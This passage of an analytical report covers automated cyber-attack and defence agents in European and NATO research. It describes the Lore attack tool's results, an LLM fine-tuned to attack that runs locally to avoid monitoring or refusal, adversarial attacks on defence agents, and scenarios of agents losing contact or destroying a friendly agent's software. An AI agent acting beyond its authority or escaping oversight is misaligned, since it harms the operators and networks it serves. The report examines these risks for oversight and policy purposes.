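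Palmer and colleagues made two changes to the standard method. They used potential-based reward shaping to speed up training. The designers give each state s a potential Φ(s), a rough measure of how promising it is, and add a bonus to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to a new state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

These bonuses give the attacker feedback on its progress before it reaches the server. An ordinary bonus for each captured machine would be risky, because the attacker could earn it repeatedly by losing and recapturing the same machine. With potentials, the attacker loses the bonus when it loses ground. If the potential at the end of the game is zero, the discounted bonuses over the whole game add up to −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. The strategy that was best without the bonuses is therefore still best with them.

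The other change was to use multiple response oracles, which lets researchers search for a best response with several learning methods and put the results in the same table. A defender that looks safe against attackers trained by one method may be vulnerable to those trained by another. The growing number of open-source training methods makes this comparison possible.

BAE Systems developed the framework within ARCD, again with Dstl funding. Its final output is a weighted group of defenders, with the weights taken from the equilibrium. This method produced the fall in exploitability to −12.50 in CAGE 2, where PPO trained the attackers. In PrimAITE, where a genetic algorithm searched for the best attacker, Miles reports a fall from 0.01938 to 0.0036, a reduction of 81%. The two environments use unrelated scales, so their exploitability figures cannot be compared directly.

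The value of −12.50 means that the search ended with a worse attacker than the ones already in the table. A true best response can never be worse than the attacker's existing strategy, because the attacker can always keep it. The negative figure therefore shows only that the defender had become harder for PPO to beat in the available training time. In PrimAITE, the search still found a slightly better attacker.

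The method treats the two sides alike, so it also produces a weighted group of attackers. Miles presents this as an advantage because such training could reveal the next generation of attack methods, including ones that target the defence agent itself. A defence ministry would want to know about these before an enemy used them. But attack methods found in a simulator are sequences of abstract moves, and their value outside it depends on how closely those moves match what a real intruder can do.

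### SVED and Lore

Sweden's FOI has gone further than most in building attackers for real machines. It has developed two attack tools that it uses in Crate, its cyber range, which runs networks of virtual machines with ordinary operating systems and software.

FOI uses the older tool, SVED ("Scanning, Vulnerabilities, Exploits and Detection"), to simulate attacks in research and exercises, according to *Redesign and Expansion of a Cybersecurity Tool* (Nilsson and Örtegren, 2025). SVED runs and records an attack automatically, but people decide beforehand what the attack will consist of. In a master's project at Lund University, Nilsson and Örtegren designed a new interface to make SVED easier to use and accessible to more people.

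Lore, developed by Hannes Holm, also automates the choice of what to do next. It can choose from about 6,000 actions, all using open-source techniques. Rules determine which actions are possible given what Lore has found so far. Machine-learning models then rank these by expected reward, and Lore carries out the most promising ones. Operators can direct it towards particular machines or adjust its general behaviour, for example to make it scan more.

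The models learned from recorded examples of actions and their results, a method called supervised learning. Holm's group found that reinforcement learning needed a daunting number of attempts, even with a cyber range available. In an earlier experiment, Holm and Rodhe used a range to collect examples for supervised learning. They attempted exploits against 1,179 machines and trained a model to predict whether a detected weakness would let an attacker in. The model was right 98.2% of the time, but a model that always predicted failure would also score well if most attempts failed. Its F1 score, which combines the share of successes it predicted with the share of its predicted successes that were real, was lower, at 0.73 out of 1.

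A defender can use such predictions to decide which weaknesses to repair first. An attacker could use them to decide which to try first.

Holm and Helgeson, in *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, compared Lore with three public tools in late 2024. The test network had 56 machines in eight segments, including an industrial control segment that an intruder could reach only through other parts of the network. Each tool started on one workstation and ran for six hours without help. The workstation ran either Windows or Linux, and the tool had either ordinary user rights or administrator rights. The 283 tests totalled almost 1,700 hours of running time.

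| Tool | Machines found (of 56) | Machines taken over (of 55) | Accounts with a password or its encoded form obtained (of 134) | Serious alerts set off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lore | 56 | 53 | 106 | 9,983 |
| Caldera | 15 | 4 | 1 | 8,604 |
| Infection Monkey | 13 | 0 | 0 | 8,736 |
| Deep Exploit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9,718 |

These figures are averages over all four starting positions. Lore took over nearly every machine in about three hours, wherever it started, and reached the control segment. Caldera, the best-known public tool, succeeded only when it started with administrator rights on Windows.

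Lore had about 6,000 actions available, while Caldera used 162 in these tests. Caldera's full set of modules nevertheless covers slightly more of the techniques in a standard catalogue of attacker behaviour, 54% against Lore's 49%. Lore's main advantage was that it could use what it gained from one action to make another possible, while the other tools soon ran out of things to try. Holm and Helgeson attribute most of this advantage to the rules that made the actions available, and less to the models that ranked them.

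Several conditions favoured Lore. Holm developed it, and the network resembled others that it had worked on, a bias that he and Helgeson acknowledge. They had added machines with exploitable software. None of the machines ran antivirus protection, and the monitoring system recorded the attacks without stopping them. Lore also set off about 10,000 serious alerts per test, so a staffed operations centre would have had many chances to notice it. Caldera's users normally adapt it to their own purposes before a test. The results show that Lore can take over a large, poorly protected network by itself, but not how it would do against active defences.

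FOI also uses Lore in exercises, where professional analysts try to find it in their logs. Holm and Helgeson know of no other tool that has fully automated the attacker in an exercise with such analysts.

### Using Lore to test trained defenders

Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues at FOI and KTH, a technical university in Stockholm, used Lore to test defence agents in *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*. They trained the agents in a simulator, then put them in charge of a 37-machine network in Crate for two hours per test. An agent could shut a machine down or cut it off from the rest of the network, but both actions counted against the agent because they interrupted people's work.

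Training the agents directly against Lore would have taken almost two years on a single network, because they needed two million steps and each step in Crate lasted 30 seconds.

Lore had two settings. In the guided setting, it ignored machines not on the fastest route to the payroll server. In the exploratory setting, it chose its targets more randomly and had more actions available. The table shows average costs (lower is better) with simulated office workers active on the network.

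| Defender | Guided Lore | Exploratory Lore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Simple rule: act on every alert | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Trained agent | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained with imperfect alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Against guided Lore, all three automated defenders did more harm than the attack itself, but against exploratory Lore, the agent trained with imperfect alerts was better than no defence. An evaluator who tested that agent against only one setting could have concluded either that it worked or that it was harmful. Lore's setting affected the results more than anything else the researchers varied, and removing a few machines from the network made no significant difference.

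False alarms caused much of the trouble. Training with imperfect alerts helped because the agent learned to wait. It waited in 94% of its decisions, compared with 85% for the other trained agent. The simulator's false alarm rate was 1% for each type of attack step, compared with 3.3% in Crate with users present, so even this agent had trained under easier conditions. The five human operators were much better at ignoring false alarms, though five people are too few for a precise comparison.

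The project also showed that a broken attacker can make a defender look good. For a time a fault stopped Lore from attacking properly, and the researchers attributed its poor results to the defence agents. They discovered the mistake only when they ran a test with no defender and got an excellent defensive score. After that they started each day by running Lore unopposed to confirm that it could still succeed.

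### Czech simulators and other European work

Two Czech universities have built environments where both attackers and defenders can operate. CYST, from Masaryk University in Brno, is a simulator that represents all activity on a network as messages between machines. Routers pass the messages on, firewalls can block them, and an agent's actions change the traffic that others see, according to *The MAL Simulator* (2026). CYST is about as detailed as CybORG. Its main developer, Martin Drašar, also co-wrote NATO's IST-152 reference architecture.

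NetSecGame comes from the Czech Technical University in Prague. *When LLMs Meet Cybersecurity* (2024) describes it as a highly modular environment for several agents at once. It became known for a 2023 experiment in which Maria Rigaki and colleagues used general-purpose language models as the attacker. *COHORT* reports that the models, with no training in the environment, matched or beat attackers trained specifically by reinforcement learning.

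The Prague group later produced Hackphyr, a language model fine-tuned to attack in NetSecGame. It runs on local hardware, so its users do not depend on a commercial provider that could monitor or refuse their requests. This helps researchers who work with sensitive data, but it would help criminals just as much. Hackphyr's targets were simulated, however, and choosing sensible moves from a game's limited set of actions is easier than making each of them work on a real computer.

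CYST and NetSecGame are both public and both run in simulation. Lore has the opposite combination, with closed code and real machines.

In Norway, a group that included Gudmund Grov of the defence research institute FFI used Caldera in 2022 to emulate attacks and generate data labelled to show which records belong to an attack. Developers need realistic data of this kind to train detection systems. *AttackMate* (2026) presents a tool that leaves traces in system logs closer to those of human attackers than standard emulation tools do. Realistic traces make it harder for a detection system to score well just by recognising the test software, but they don't make an attack harder to detect.

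### Whether to publish attack automation

The strongest practical reason for building automated attackers is to save human labour. A large exercise such as Locked Shields, which the CCDCOE runs every year, can involve a hundred attackers who each spend weeks preparing and carrying out their attacks. A full check of a large organisation's network can take thousands of hours. A fair comparison of defenders also requires repeating the same attack a hundred times, which an automated attacker can do but no human team would.

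Miles, Farmer and colleagues describe the release of so much defence research as exceptional and justify it by the benefit to society and global security. They want to give others enough technical detail to reproduce and improve on the results, so that the research also benefits people outside defence. Publication also lets others find mistakes. Rice and colleagues could find the hidden penalty in CAGE 4 only because they had the software.

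Critics worry that the same tools help attackers. Trend Micro's *Red Team Tools* warns that malicious actors have increasingly used red-team software against real victims. *SoK* (2020), Zilberman and colleagues' survey of open-source attack emulators, found that such tools can make up for expertise that a red team lacks. The survey presents this as a benefit, but the main objection to the tools is that they could do the same for criminals.

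The strength of the objection depends on what a laboratory releases. BT's simulated attacker has three abstract actions and would be nearly useless to an intruder. Caldera acts on real machines, but in Holm and Helgeson's tests it took over only 7% of them without adaptation, so it would be of little use to a beginner. Lore took over 97%, and a public release could give an unskilled person an ability that now takes a capable team. One of its functions, sending deceptive emails, works only inside Crate, but most of its actions are not tied to the range.

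FOI keeps Lore's code closed but publishes data from the tests, which lets defenders study the recorded attacks. Holm and Helgeson released a list of every action each tool performed, and they note that others could reproduce Lore's behaviour in a given scenario from its logs, because the individual techniques are all public. Nyberg and colleagues also released their logs and training simulator. FOI withholds the part of Lore that decides which action to take in a new situation, so an attacker would have to rebuild it.

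Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that outside researchers cannot repeat their evaluation, because neither Lore nor the test network is available. Another laboratory can check their analysis of the logs, but it cannot test its own defence agent against the same attacker and compare the results.

Holm and Helgeson expect tools built from large collections of rules to give way to tools that use language models, which can suggest and rank actions from a simple instruction. They are adding language models to Lore for problems that have no general solution. If widely available models can supply the decision-making that FOI withholds, keeping Lore's rules secret will do less to limit who can automate an attack.

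## What the European Defence Fund is paying for

The EDF is paying 28 organisations from 15 countries to develop cyber-defence agents together in a project called AIDA (Artificial Intelligence Deployable Agent), whereas Britain's ARCD programme and FOI's work in Sweden each served one government. Thales, which also took part in the NATO group that designed AICA, calls AIDA the first European framework project to support the AICA concept (*Thales and partners selected for first European project to develop sovereign AI*, EDR Magazine, 2024).

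The EU has put more than €5 billion into joint defence research and development through the EDF since 2021, according to the European Commission's *EDF 2025 call results*. The €26 million for AIDA is about 0.5% of that. The fund also supports cyber ranges, automated security testing, command systems and a toolbox for information warfare, some of which have a more direct offensive use than AIDA.

### Who runs AIDA

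The European Commission's official project sheet, *AIDA* (2024), lists a total cost of €32,453,332 and a maximum EU contribution of €26 million, about 80%. In EDF development projects, national defence ministries or the companies normally cover the rest. Work began on 1 December 2024 and will last 42 months, according to *AIDA*, a summary by the project's Greek partner, Space Hellas. It should therefore finish around the end of May 2028.

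The Estonian foundation CR14 coordinates the project as a whole, and Thales is the technical coordinator, according to Thales's own statement. The Commission's sheet also lists CR14 as coordinator. Thales's technical role explains why Defence Industry Europe's *Thales to lead European AI-driven cyberdefence project for aircraft systems* describes Thales as the leader. CR14 runs cyber ranges, so it can also host realistic tests.

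The sources also differ on the number of participants. The Commission's sheet names 24, while Thales lists 28, adding three more Thales companies and Telespazio, a space company that Leonardo and Thales own jointly. The Commission's *European Defence Fund 2021 calls for proposals results* explains that the project sheets list only direct beneficiaries and leave out affiliated companies and subcontractors, which probably accounts for the difference. Five of the 28 participants on the longer list belong to Thales.

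Most of the consortium's members are companies, but it also includes Norway's FFI, Romania's defence ministry and Poland's Military University of Technology. These three can take what they learn directly to their governments, as the members of a NATO task group do.

### What the consortium plans to build

AIDA is meant to produce several agents and a common framework for building and running them. Space Hellas describes agents for every stage of a cyber incident, from preparation through response to lessons learned. The agents should work on crewed and uncrewed vehicles and on fixed and mobile systems, alongside the security tools armed forces already have.

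The consortium wants to bring prototypes for all military domains to technology readiness level 7 out of 9, at which a prototype works in an operational environment. That is a large step from AICAproto21 and its single fixed response.

Indra, a Spanish defence and technology company, is building the core of a wider environment in which users will be able to assemble, train, configure, test, deploy and operate agents. The core will deploy, monitor and recover the agents, and connect them to the military's command systems. An operator could, for example, install an agent on a ship, monitor it from a central platform and withdraw it if it went wrong. Being able to withdraw agents would partly answer Bontchev's objection about loss of control, but only while the link to them was working.

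The management core may prove more widely useful than any single agent. Space Hellas writes that the management modules could become a pan-European platform for "cyber (defence) AI agents". The brackets around "defence" may just be loose drafting, but the work of installing agents on machines, tracking them and retrieving them does not depend much on what the agents are for.

Indra lists the combat functions that the agents will support "in and through cyberspace": movement, intelligence, fire, sustainment, command and control, protection and information. This is close to a standard military list of everything a force does in battle, and supporting "fire" need not mean cyberattack. An agent that keeps malware out of an artillery unit's computers also supports fire. Indra's head of cyber defence uses more aggressive language about strategy, speaking of deciding faster than the enemy and "constantly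 generating dilemmas" to slow the enemy's decisions, which goes beyond removing malware.

Indra also coordinates the only AIDA demonstration that uses the agents in military cyberspace operations. It will include a demonstrator in Spain to explore what the agents could add to SCOMCE, the Spanish forces' cyberspace combat system. Indra expects agents to work independently or as a swarm, so the consortium has taken up two of the arrangements the NATO group left open.

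Thales leads the work on aircraft and plans a prototype to protect a combat aircraft's electronic-warfare equipment, which detects and jams enemy radar. The agents are meant to be "frugal", meaning they need little data or computing power, because both are limited on an aircraft. Thales will test them against attacks that combine cyber and electromagnetic methods, and against adversarial attacks, which feed an AI system misleading inputs to cause errors.

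In AIDA, Thales's Friendly Hacker Unit will carry out the adversarial attacks and then design countermeasures to protect the agents. In 2023 the unit took part in a French government challenge that involved finding training data that had been deleted from an AI system. An enemy who captured a defence agent might similarly recover details of the networks it had trained on. The unit's skill in attacking AI systems would also help someone who wanted to fool another country's automated defences.

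The public accounts from Thales, Indra and Space Hellas describe plans but give no test results. According to the dates Space Hellas gives, AIDA had completed 24 of its 42 months by 1 December 2026.

### What the call text requires

AIDA responds to the topic "Deployable Autonomous AI Agent" in the European Commission's *EDF 2023 Call topic descriptions* (2023). The Commission set aside €26 million for the topic and expected to fund one proposal. In these texts, "must" marks a condition and "should" marks an expectation. The table, based on the Commission's full text of the topic, separates conditions from expectations for the subjects that most affect how an agent could behave.

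| Subject | Condition ("must") | Expectation ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Automated and semi-automated incident management over the whole incident cycle | Able to work autonomously where its owners deploy it |
| Human control | Support for operators, analysts and decision-makers | People can interrupt it and follow the reasoning behind its decisions |
| Active response | Covered only as part of incident management | No list of responses |
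| Simulated attack | No automated attacker | Test cases that generate training data, with and without human operators |
| Testing | A live-fire exercise "against real defenders" | Reuse of existing reference systems or development of new ones |

**Autonomy and human control.** The Commission expects somebody to be able to interrupt the agent, which is a weaker form of control than requiring a person to approve each action. Interruption works if a supervisor has a connection to the agent and enough time to see what it is doing. In NATO's illustrative timeline, Blue-17 could have met this expectation and still destroyed another agent's software before anyone stepped in. The topic does not set out what the agent may do after it loses contact, and NATO's Allied Command Transformation also put off that question in 2026.

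**Active response.** In its introduction to the topic, the Commission says AI might make possible defences that "automatically interdict attackers and reshape networks", but this is not a condition for the grant. The conditions concentrate on techniques for detecting and understanding an enemy's activity, building up knowledge about the owner's "own protected" systems, and collecting and storing information. Incident management includes responding to an intrusion, so an agent that only watched would not meet the conditions. The topic text neither requires nor bans action on anyone else's computers. Any such limit would have to come from the fund's general rules or from the consortium.

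The Commission asks for self-learning algorithms and mentions learning "from self-play alone" as a way round the shortage of training data. Self-play needs an automated opponent, so the consortium has a reason to build or borrow an attacking agent, known as a red agent. But it can also get attacks from live-fire exercises, in which human teams defend real machines against attackers in real time. The Commission wants the defensive agent to learn from the data of several such exercises.

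The phrase "against real defenders" probably means that the agent would defend its own network while human teams defended theirs. It could suggest that the agent is supposed to attack them, but the Commission asks for a method of comparing the agent with "actual defending teams" in an exercise where the agent is competing. Such an exercise would be harder than most simulator tests. If several teams faced the same attackers on similar networks, it would also be fairer than NATO's 2022 trial, which mixed the agent's work with that of its operators.

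The Commission's idea of an agent is broad. It also expects the result to build on a "general-purpose AI agent" that can work in different environments, and to include modules that match an opponent's behaviour to known patterns. One of the two frameworks it suggests for this matching, RICHDATA, describes the stages of a disinformation campaign rather than a network intrusion.

Although the Commission was paying to develop the field, it warned that AI might make clashes between states in cyberspace more aggressive and less stable. In the funding topic, it proposed mostly more defence as the remedy, together with an ethics assessment.

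### The projects around AIDA

AIDA follows earlier research on automating the response to cyber incidents. A 2021 call, hosted by idD Portugal Defence, describes attacks in which "the situation develops faster than a human being may follow" without help. EU-GUARDIAN and AInception both answered that call. The European Commission's *EU-GUARDIAN* (2022) lists the project's budget as €13.5 million over 36 months, all from the EU, with Indra as coordinator. The grant covers research, studies and design but not a full prototype. Indra expected the first proofs of concept, small trials that show an idea can work, in late 2025.

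AInception uses AI to improve cyber-defence operations. It was one of four AI projects that together received about €25.6 million, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. ACTING, a project from the same year, is meant to create a platform and network of European centres for cyber training and exercises.

Other projects provide ranges where agents and people can practise. The European Commission's *FACT* (2023) describes a federated range for testing systems that combine computers and physical equipment. The EU is contributing €26.9 million, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg is the coordinator. The European Commission's *NEWSROOM* (2023) describes a €10 million research project, coordinated by the Austrian Institute of Technology, that will use ranges to test software for cyber situational awareness, an up-to-date picture of what is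 happening on the networks and what it means for the mission. A year after AIDA's call, the European Commission's *EDF calls for proposals 2024* offered €48 million for a "Next-Generation Cooperative Cyber Range", the fund's largest cyber item in this group.

| Project or call topic | Round | EU money | Intended output |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU-GUARDIAN | 2021 | €13.5m | Designs and proofs of concept for automating incident management |
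| AInception | 2021 | Part of €25.6m for four projects | AI methods for cyber-defence operations |
| EUCINF | 2022 | €33.0m | Toolbox for cyber and information warfare |
| FACT | 2022 | €26.9m | Shared tools and architecture for linked test ranges |
| NEWSROOM | 2022 | €10.0m | Design of a situational-awareness platform |
| AIDA | 2023 | €26.0m | Prototype agents and a system to manage them |
| Situational awareness (topic) | 2023 | €20m offered | Demonstrators that help commanders plan cyberspace operations |
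| Cooperative cyber range (topic) | 2024 | €48m offered | Next-generation cyber range |
| Cyber-defence operations (topic) | 2025 | €34m offered | Prototype for automating and coordinating cyberspace operations |

FACT and the 2024 range account for about €75 million, nearly three times AIDA's grant. A range is useful for training in attack as well as defence, because the people who play the intruders practise there as much as the defenders do.

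The same organisations appear in several projects: Indra and Leonardo are in EU-GUARDIAN, EUCINF and AIDA, and the Austrian Institute of Technology is in EUCINF, FACT, NEWSROOM and AIDA. This overlap saves money because a consortium can build on software its members already know. The staff who automate network defence may also share an employer, or an office, with those who work on information warfare.

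### From awareness to opportunity

Indra led ECYSAP, which began under the EDF's predecessor programme and developed a platform for real-time cyber situational awareness in military operations. Indra now leads the project's continuation, ECYSAP EYE.

ECYSAP EYE probably answers the 2023 topic on situational awareness. The Commission told applicants for that topic to show how they would complement the call behind the original ECYSAP. The topic has a clearer offensive side than AIDA's. The Commission wants software that finds "threatening situations (for mitigation)" and "mission-centric opportunities (for exploitation)". It suggests assessing opportunities related to the missions and centres of gravity of adversaries and even neutral parties. A centre of gravity is a source of strength on which a force depends, so finding an opponent's is a normal step in planning an attack.

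The software would advise commanders and would not break into anything. But unlike a program that only guards friendly machines, it needs information about what an enemy relies on. In this respect, a project on awareness may be closer to offensive planning than one on autonomous agents, even though it sounds more passive.

Another 2023 topic directly covers the means of attack. The Commission offered to fund user-friendly software that at least partly automates penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a network to find its weaknesses. According to Tena's *Automation of security penetration tests*, the research has to be based on cases where the system's owner runs the test. An owner can supply passwords, a map of the network and permission to continue after an alarm. A tool that depended on such help would be less useful against an unwilling target. But the limit applies to the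 cases studied, and the techniques for choosing and carrying out each step could work without the owner's consent. FOI's Lore, for example, needed only ordinary user rights on one workstation.

### EUCINF and information warfare

EUCINF, the European Cyber and Information Warfare Toolbox, is larger than AIDA. The European Commission's *EUCINF* (2023) puts its cost at €41.2 million and the EU's share at €33.0 million, with Airbus Defence and Space as coordinator and 22 members. It was due to run from 1 December 2023 to 1 December 2026, according to CyberDataLab's *EUCINF*. The consortium planned a set of software components that armed forces can combine, a testbed to check that they fit together, and a store where users can get them. Space Hellas' *EUCINF* lists "mission management and countermeasures" among the toolbox's functions.

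The call behind it, the European Commission's *Cyber and Information Warfare Toolbox* (2022), opens with disinformation and deep fakes as threats to Europe. The listed uses are defensive as well: attacks on deployed forces, and hybrid attacks on critical services below the threshold of war. Several of the requirements nevertheless describe functions that could serve both sides of an information campaign:

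- **Influence modelling.** The software should model how influence and opinions spread, analyse users' behaviour and detect communities in social networks. The Commission wants this "in favour or against Information Warfare Operations".
- **Threat targeting.** The Commission lists this with detection, analysis and the fusion of data.
- **Countermeasures.** It asks for detection and "appropriate countermeasures", and for a concept of use that is consistent with the rules of engagement.
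- **Tracing.** The software should identify hostile accounts and groups and, where possible, give hints about the physical source of a campaign.

The most revealing phrase is "in favour", because a model that shows which communities will pass on a false story, and through whom, can help a government limit the damage or choose where to plant a story of its own. The Commission also allows studies of state-led communication campaigns by both "blue" (one's own side) and "red" (the opponent). "Threat targeting" is harder to interpret, as it may mean deciding which threats deserve attention or selecting the people and systems behind them for action.

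Airbus' *The European Cyber and Information Warfare Toolbox project* (2023) lists developers of "effectors" among the partners. In military use, an effector is anything that produces an effect on a target, such as a missile or a jammer. Airbus is describing what some partners do in general, so the word does not show that they are building an effector for EUCINF.

The call requires tools that could help an attacker persuade people and identify whom to act against, but no software for breaking into computers. An agent from AIDA would therefore be useful to a different kind of attacker than a component from EUCINF.

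### The 2025 selections and the 2026 calls

On 15 April 2026 the Commission announced the results of the Fund's 2025 round. It chose 57 projects, which will receive about €1.07 billion in total, according to Defense News' *EU pumps over 1 billion into defense R&D centered around Ukraine war* (2026). One of them, STRATUS, covers AI-powered cyber defence for drone swarms and has a Ukrainian subcontractor.

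STRATUS probably answers a topic on the resilience of autonomous vehicles in the European Commission's *2025 call topics description* (2025). The Commission wanted software that detects an attack, assesses its effect on the mission and produces a response that a vehicle can apply autonomously. Applicants also had to model attacks, catalogue them and run them in a simulation of the vehicle's surroundings. Unlike AIDA's topic, this one makes simulated attack an explicit task. A catalogue of attacks that work against drones would be useful both for bringing drones down and for keeping them flying, and most European forces now need to do both.

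The topic with the broadest aims, "Improved cyber defence operations capabilities", has a budget of €34 million. An earlier project, EU-GUARDIAN, was to automate "larger parts of incident management and cyber defence processes". For the new topic, the Commission asked in 2025 for solutions that automate "larger parts" of military cyberspace operations, synchronised with physical action, to present "multiple dilemmas to adversaries". It also asked for the coordination of "cyber combat operations".

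One passage describes units and operators who can "autonomously assess the situation, identify targets, and take appropriate courses of action". These units and operators are people or teams, and the passage is about passing decisions down the chain of command. "Autonomously" may mean only that they act without waiting for headquarters, not that software selects and attacks targets by itself. The Commission also wants AI that commanders can understand, human oversight, and logs that show who did what and whether it was lawful.

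Even on this cautious reading, the scope has widened, because NATO uses the term "cyberspace operations" for both defence and attack, and the requirements do not limit the system to defence. The topic's title does contain the word "defence", and its expected benefits include protecting mission networks. A buyer who wanted a purely defensive tool could adopt only the requirements on self-adapting protection.

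The winner is probably ECC2. Kongsberg, one of its members, describes it as a sovereign command and control system that lets the EU and its member states "coordinate and execute operations in cyberspace". It would give planners one place from which to direct defensive agents and, if a country connected them, offensive tools, though a command system does not itself provide the means of attack. The Commission asked for projects on this topic to last no more than 24 months, so a prototype could arrive at about the same time as AIDA's.

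The trend does not continue in the 2026 round. The only topic under the cyber heading in the European Commission's *EDF calls for proposals 2026* is quantum-secured tactical networks, with €14 million. This topic is about protecting communications and has little to do with agents. Agent software could still receive funding through topics on drones or command systems, and work from the earlier rounds will continue for several years.

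### What the public documents leave out

The public can read what the Commission asked for and an outline of what the winners promised. The designs, code and test reports mostly go to the Commission, the consortium and the ministries that support a project. The project sheets give little detail. AIDA's describes €32 million of work in a few sentences, and the Commission says in its *Result of the EDF 2022 Calls for Proposals* (2023) that such sheets are for information only.

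The published plans for AIDA do not specify which actions an agent may take, on which machines it may take them, or which part of the software enforces these limits. They also do not specify whether the agents train against an automated attacker and, if so, who may keep and modify it afterwards. They leave open what a defence ministry may change once it has its own copy.

An enemy who knew an agent's responses could plan around them, so even a purely defensive project would have reason to withhold much of this. AIDA's secrecy therefore does not show whether the project is also meant for attack. EUCINF presents the same difficulty. A list of the countermeasures in its store of components would largely settle whether "in favour" of information warfare was a drafting error or an intended requirement.

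## AI agents in the research and exercises of NATO's Tallinn centre

The CCDCOE in Tallinn is more open about attack than the EDF. Speakers at its annual conference discussed autonomous attack software several years before IST-152 began work on the AICA. The centre also runs an exercise that trains people in offensive cyber operations, where some participants learned to build AI agents in November 2026.

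### Early papers on autonomous agents

In *Artificial Intelligence in Cyber Defense*, a paper for the 2011 conference, the Estonian computer scientist Enn Tyugu argued that people could not handle the speed and volume of data in cyber defence without considerable automation. Software with fixed rules would not be enough, because attacks kept changing. Tyugu found that useful applications of AI already existed, mainly neural networks that guarded the edge of a network, but that software to help people decide how to respond was still an unsolved problem. The problem remained ten years later, when AICAproto21 had one fixed response to every alert.

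*Command and Control of Cyber Weapons*, Tyugu's paper for the 2012 conference, treats such weapons as intelligent agents. The more a weapon decides for itself, the harder it is to command. It might misunderstand its situation, misinterpret an order, lose contact with its commanders, or form an unwanted coalition with other agents. Most of these dangers apply to defence agents too. In NATO's illustrative timeline, for example, the defence agent Blue-17 gets no answer from its command node and then destroys a friendly agent's software because of an invalid signature.

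In *Autonomous Intelligent Agents in Cyber Offence*, written for the 2013 conference, the Italian security consultant Alessandro Guarino examined how attackers could use such agents. He observed that research on AI in cyber conflict had mostly dealt with defence. Malware usually follows instructions prepared for a known target or takes orders from a remote operator. Preparing the instructions requires good intelligence in advance, and the operator's messages can reveal the intruder. An autonomous agent could gather information after it arrived and choose its next step from what it found, so it would need less preparation and less contact. The drawback is a loss of control. Guarino also considered how the law of armed conflict would apply to such an agent and who would answer for its actions.

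The argument resembles the case for the AICA. IST-152 wanted an agent that could work without a link in case the enemy jammed it, while Guarino's attacker would avoid using a link because a defender might notice it. Both agents have to understand an unfamiliar situation and act without instructions. However, the AICA's owners install it with administrator privileges and a description of the system, whereas an attacker's agent has to obtain access and information itself.

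Guarino and Mauno Pihelgas, a researcher at the Tallinn centre, later co-wrote the AICA report with Kott and colleagues. Their involvement shows that knowledge about agents that attack went into the design of one that defends. A group preparing to fight autonomous malware would want someone who had thought about how it might behave, so their involvement is not evidence that the AICA was meant for attack.

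### How Crossed Swords became an offensive exercise

Crossed Swords once had a narrower purpose. Cowan, a defence journalist, reported that an early edition, with more than 100 participants from 21 countries, aimed to train the specialists who play the attackers at Locked Shields. Locked Shields is mainly defensive but needs many skilled opponents. Its 2026 edition brought together more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to NATO CCDCOE's *World's largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

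By 2024 NATO CCDCOE was describing Crossed Swords as an exercise in offence for its own sake. In its news headlines that December, the centre called it an "offensive cyber operations exercise" and said it would cover the entire offensive "cyber kill chain", the stages of an attack from studying the target to achieving the intended effect. The corresponding headline for 2025 does not contain the word "offensive".

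The exercise did not become more defensive. Estonian World's *Cyber exercise Crossed Swords starts in Tallinn* (2025) reports that participants trained for both defensive and "full-spectrum offensive" operations in a simulated conflict. The centre's director, Tõnis Saar, said that "we need to adopt a wartime mentality, including strong offensive cyber capabilities". The security company mnemonic, which took part for the first time that year, describes Crossed Swords as mainly offensive, with some defence and information operations.

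Two cyber headquarters directed the operations in 2025, each for a fictional country. Estonia's Cyber Command led one, and NATO's own cyber operations and cyber security centres led the other, according to Estonian World. In real operations NATO must ask its members for offensive effects under SCEPVA, so its staff may have practised directing units they could not command in a war. Playing a fictional country allows this without a change in NATO policy.

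*Exercise Crossed Swords*, a presentation by Dall and Hladky, two of the 2025 exercise's organisers, lists offensive units "under command" and others made up of volunteers. The organisers wanted to test how armed forces might work with civilian hackers like those of Ukraine's IT Army. They also tried a digital version of the Red Cross emblem, which marks computer systems as protected. An autonomous agent could check for the emblem before acting, although the presentation does not connect it with the AI experiment.

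Participants take their training back to units with real missions. Members of the 175th Cyberspace Operations Group from Maryland, for example, trained with Estonian partners, according to an official US National Guard account. Participants probably matter more to the spread of offensive skills than any software they use in Tallinn.

### Using language models to plan operations in 2025

The AI experiment in 2025 involved planning only. Dall and Hladky describe a self-hosted server with limited computing power, freely available software and open language models, which anyone can download and run. About 240 people from 40 nations attended the exercise. Participants in the experiment planned first without AI and then with it.

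The models had to answer questions about invented countries and a conflict that did not appear in their training data, so the organisers used retrieval-augmented generation. In this method, software divides a collection of documents into short passages. When a planner asks a question, the software finds the passages that match it best and gives them to the model with the question. The model can then base its answer on these passages, though it may still misread them, and the search may miss a relevant passage.

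The collection included the exercise's scenario, country descriptions and starting conditions. It also included NATO's directive for planning operations, its doctrine for cyberspace operations and templates for analysing a country's politics, economy, infrastructure and people. Almost none of this material is specific to defence. A planner could ask the same system which services a friendly population or an enemy depends on.

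Dall and Hladky report that the system produced results in seconds that would otherwise have taken several hours to compile. They add that planners needed expertise to write a useful question and to find errors and gaps in the answer. Checking the answer reduces the time saved. For example, if a planner needs three hours to compile an analysis but two hours to check one from a model, the model saves one hour.

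The presentation contains no measurements, and the experiment's design would have made them hard to interpret. The participants used AI on their second attempt, when they already knew the scenario better, so they might have improved without it. Starting half of them with AI and the other half without it would have separated the effect of the model from that of practice. The organisers described the work as initial experimentation, and a simple trial was reasonable for that purpose.

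The comparison at Locked Shields 2025 between an AI agent's written plans and those of 17 human teams was a better test, because with 17 teams an evaluator can see how much competent planners differ. If the agent chooses to protect different systems than one team did, it may have made a mistake, or it may have made the same choice as some of the other teams.

People made the decisions in the Crossed Swords experiment, and the models had no reported means of acting on a network. Dall and Hladky expect AI's role to grow. They list offensive, defensive and intelligence-gathering cyber operations among its military uses, and think "national" AI agents that defend their countries' interests might compete with each other.

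### Building agents at Crossed Swords in 2026

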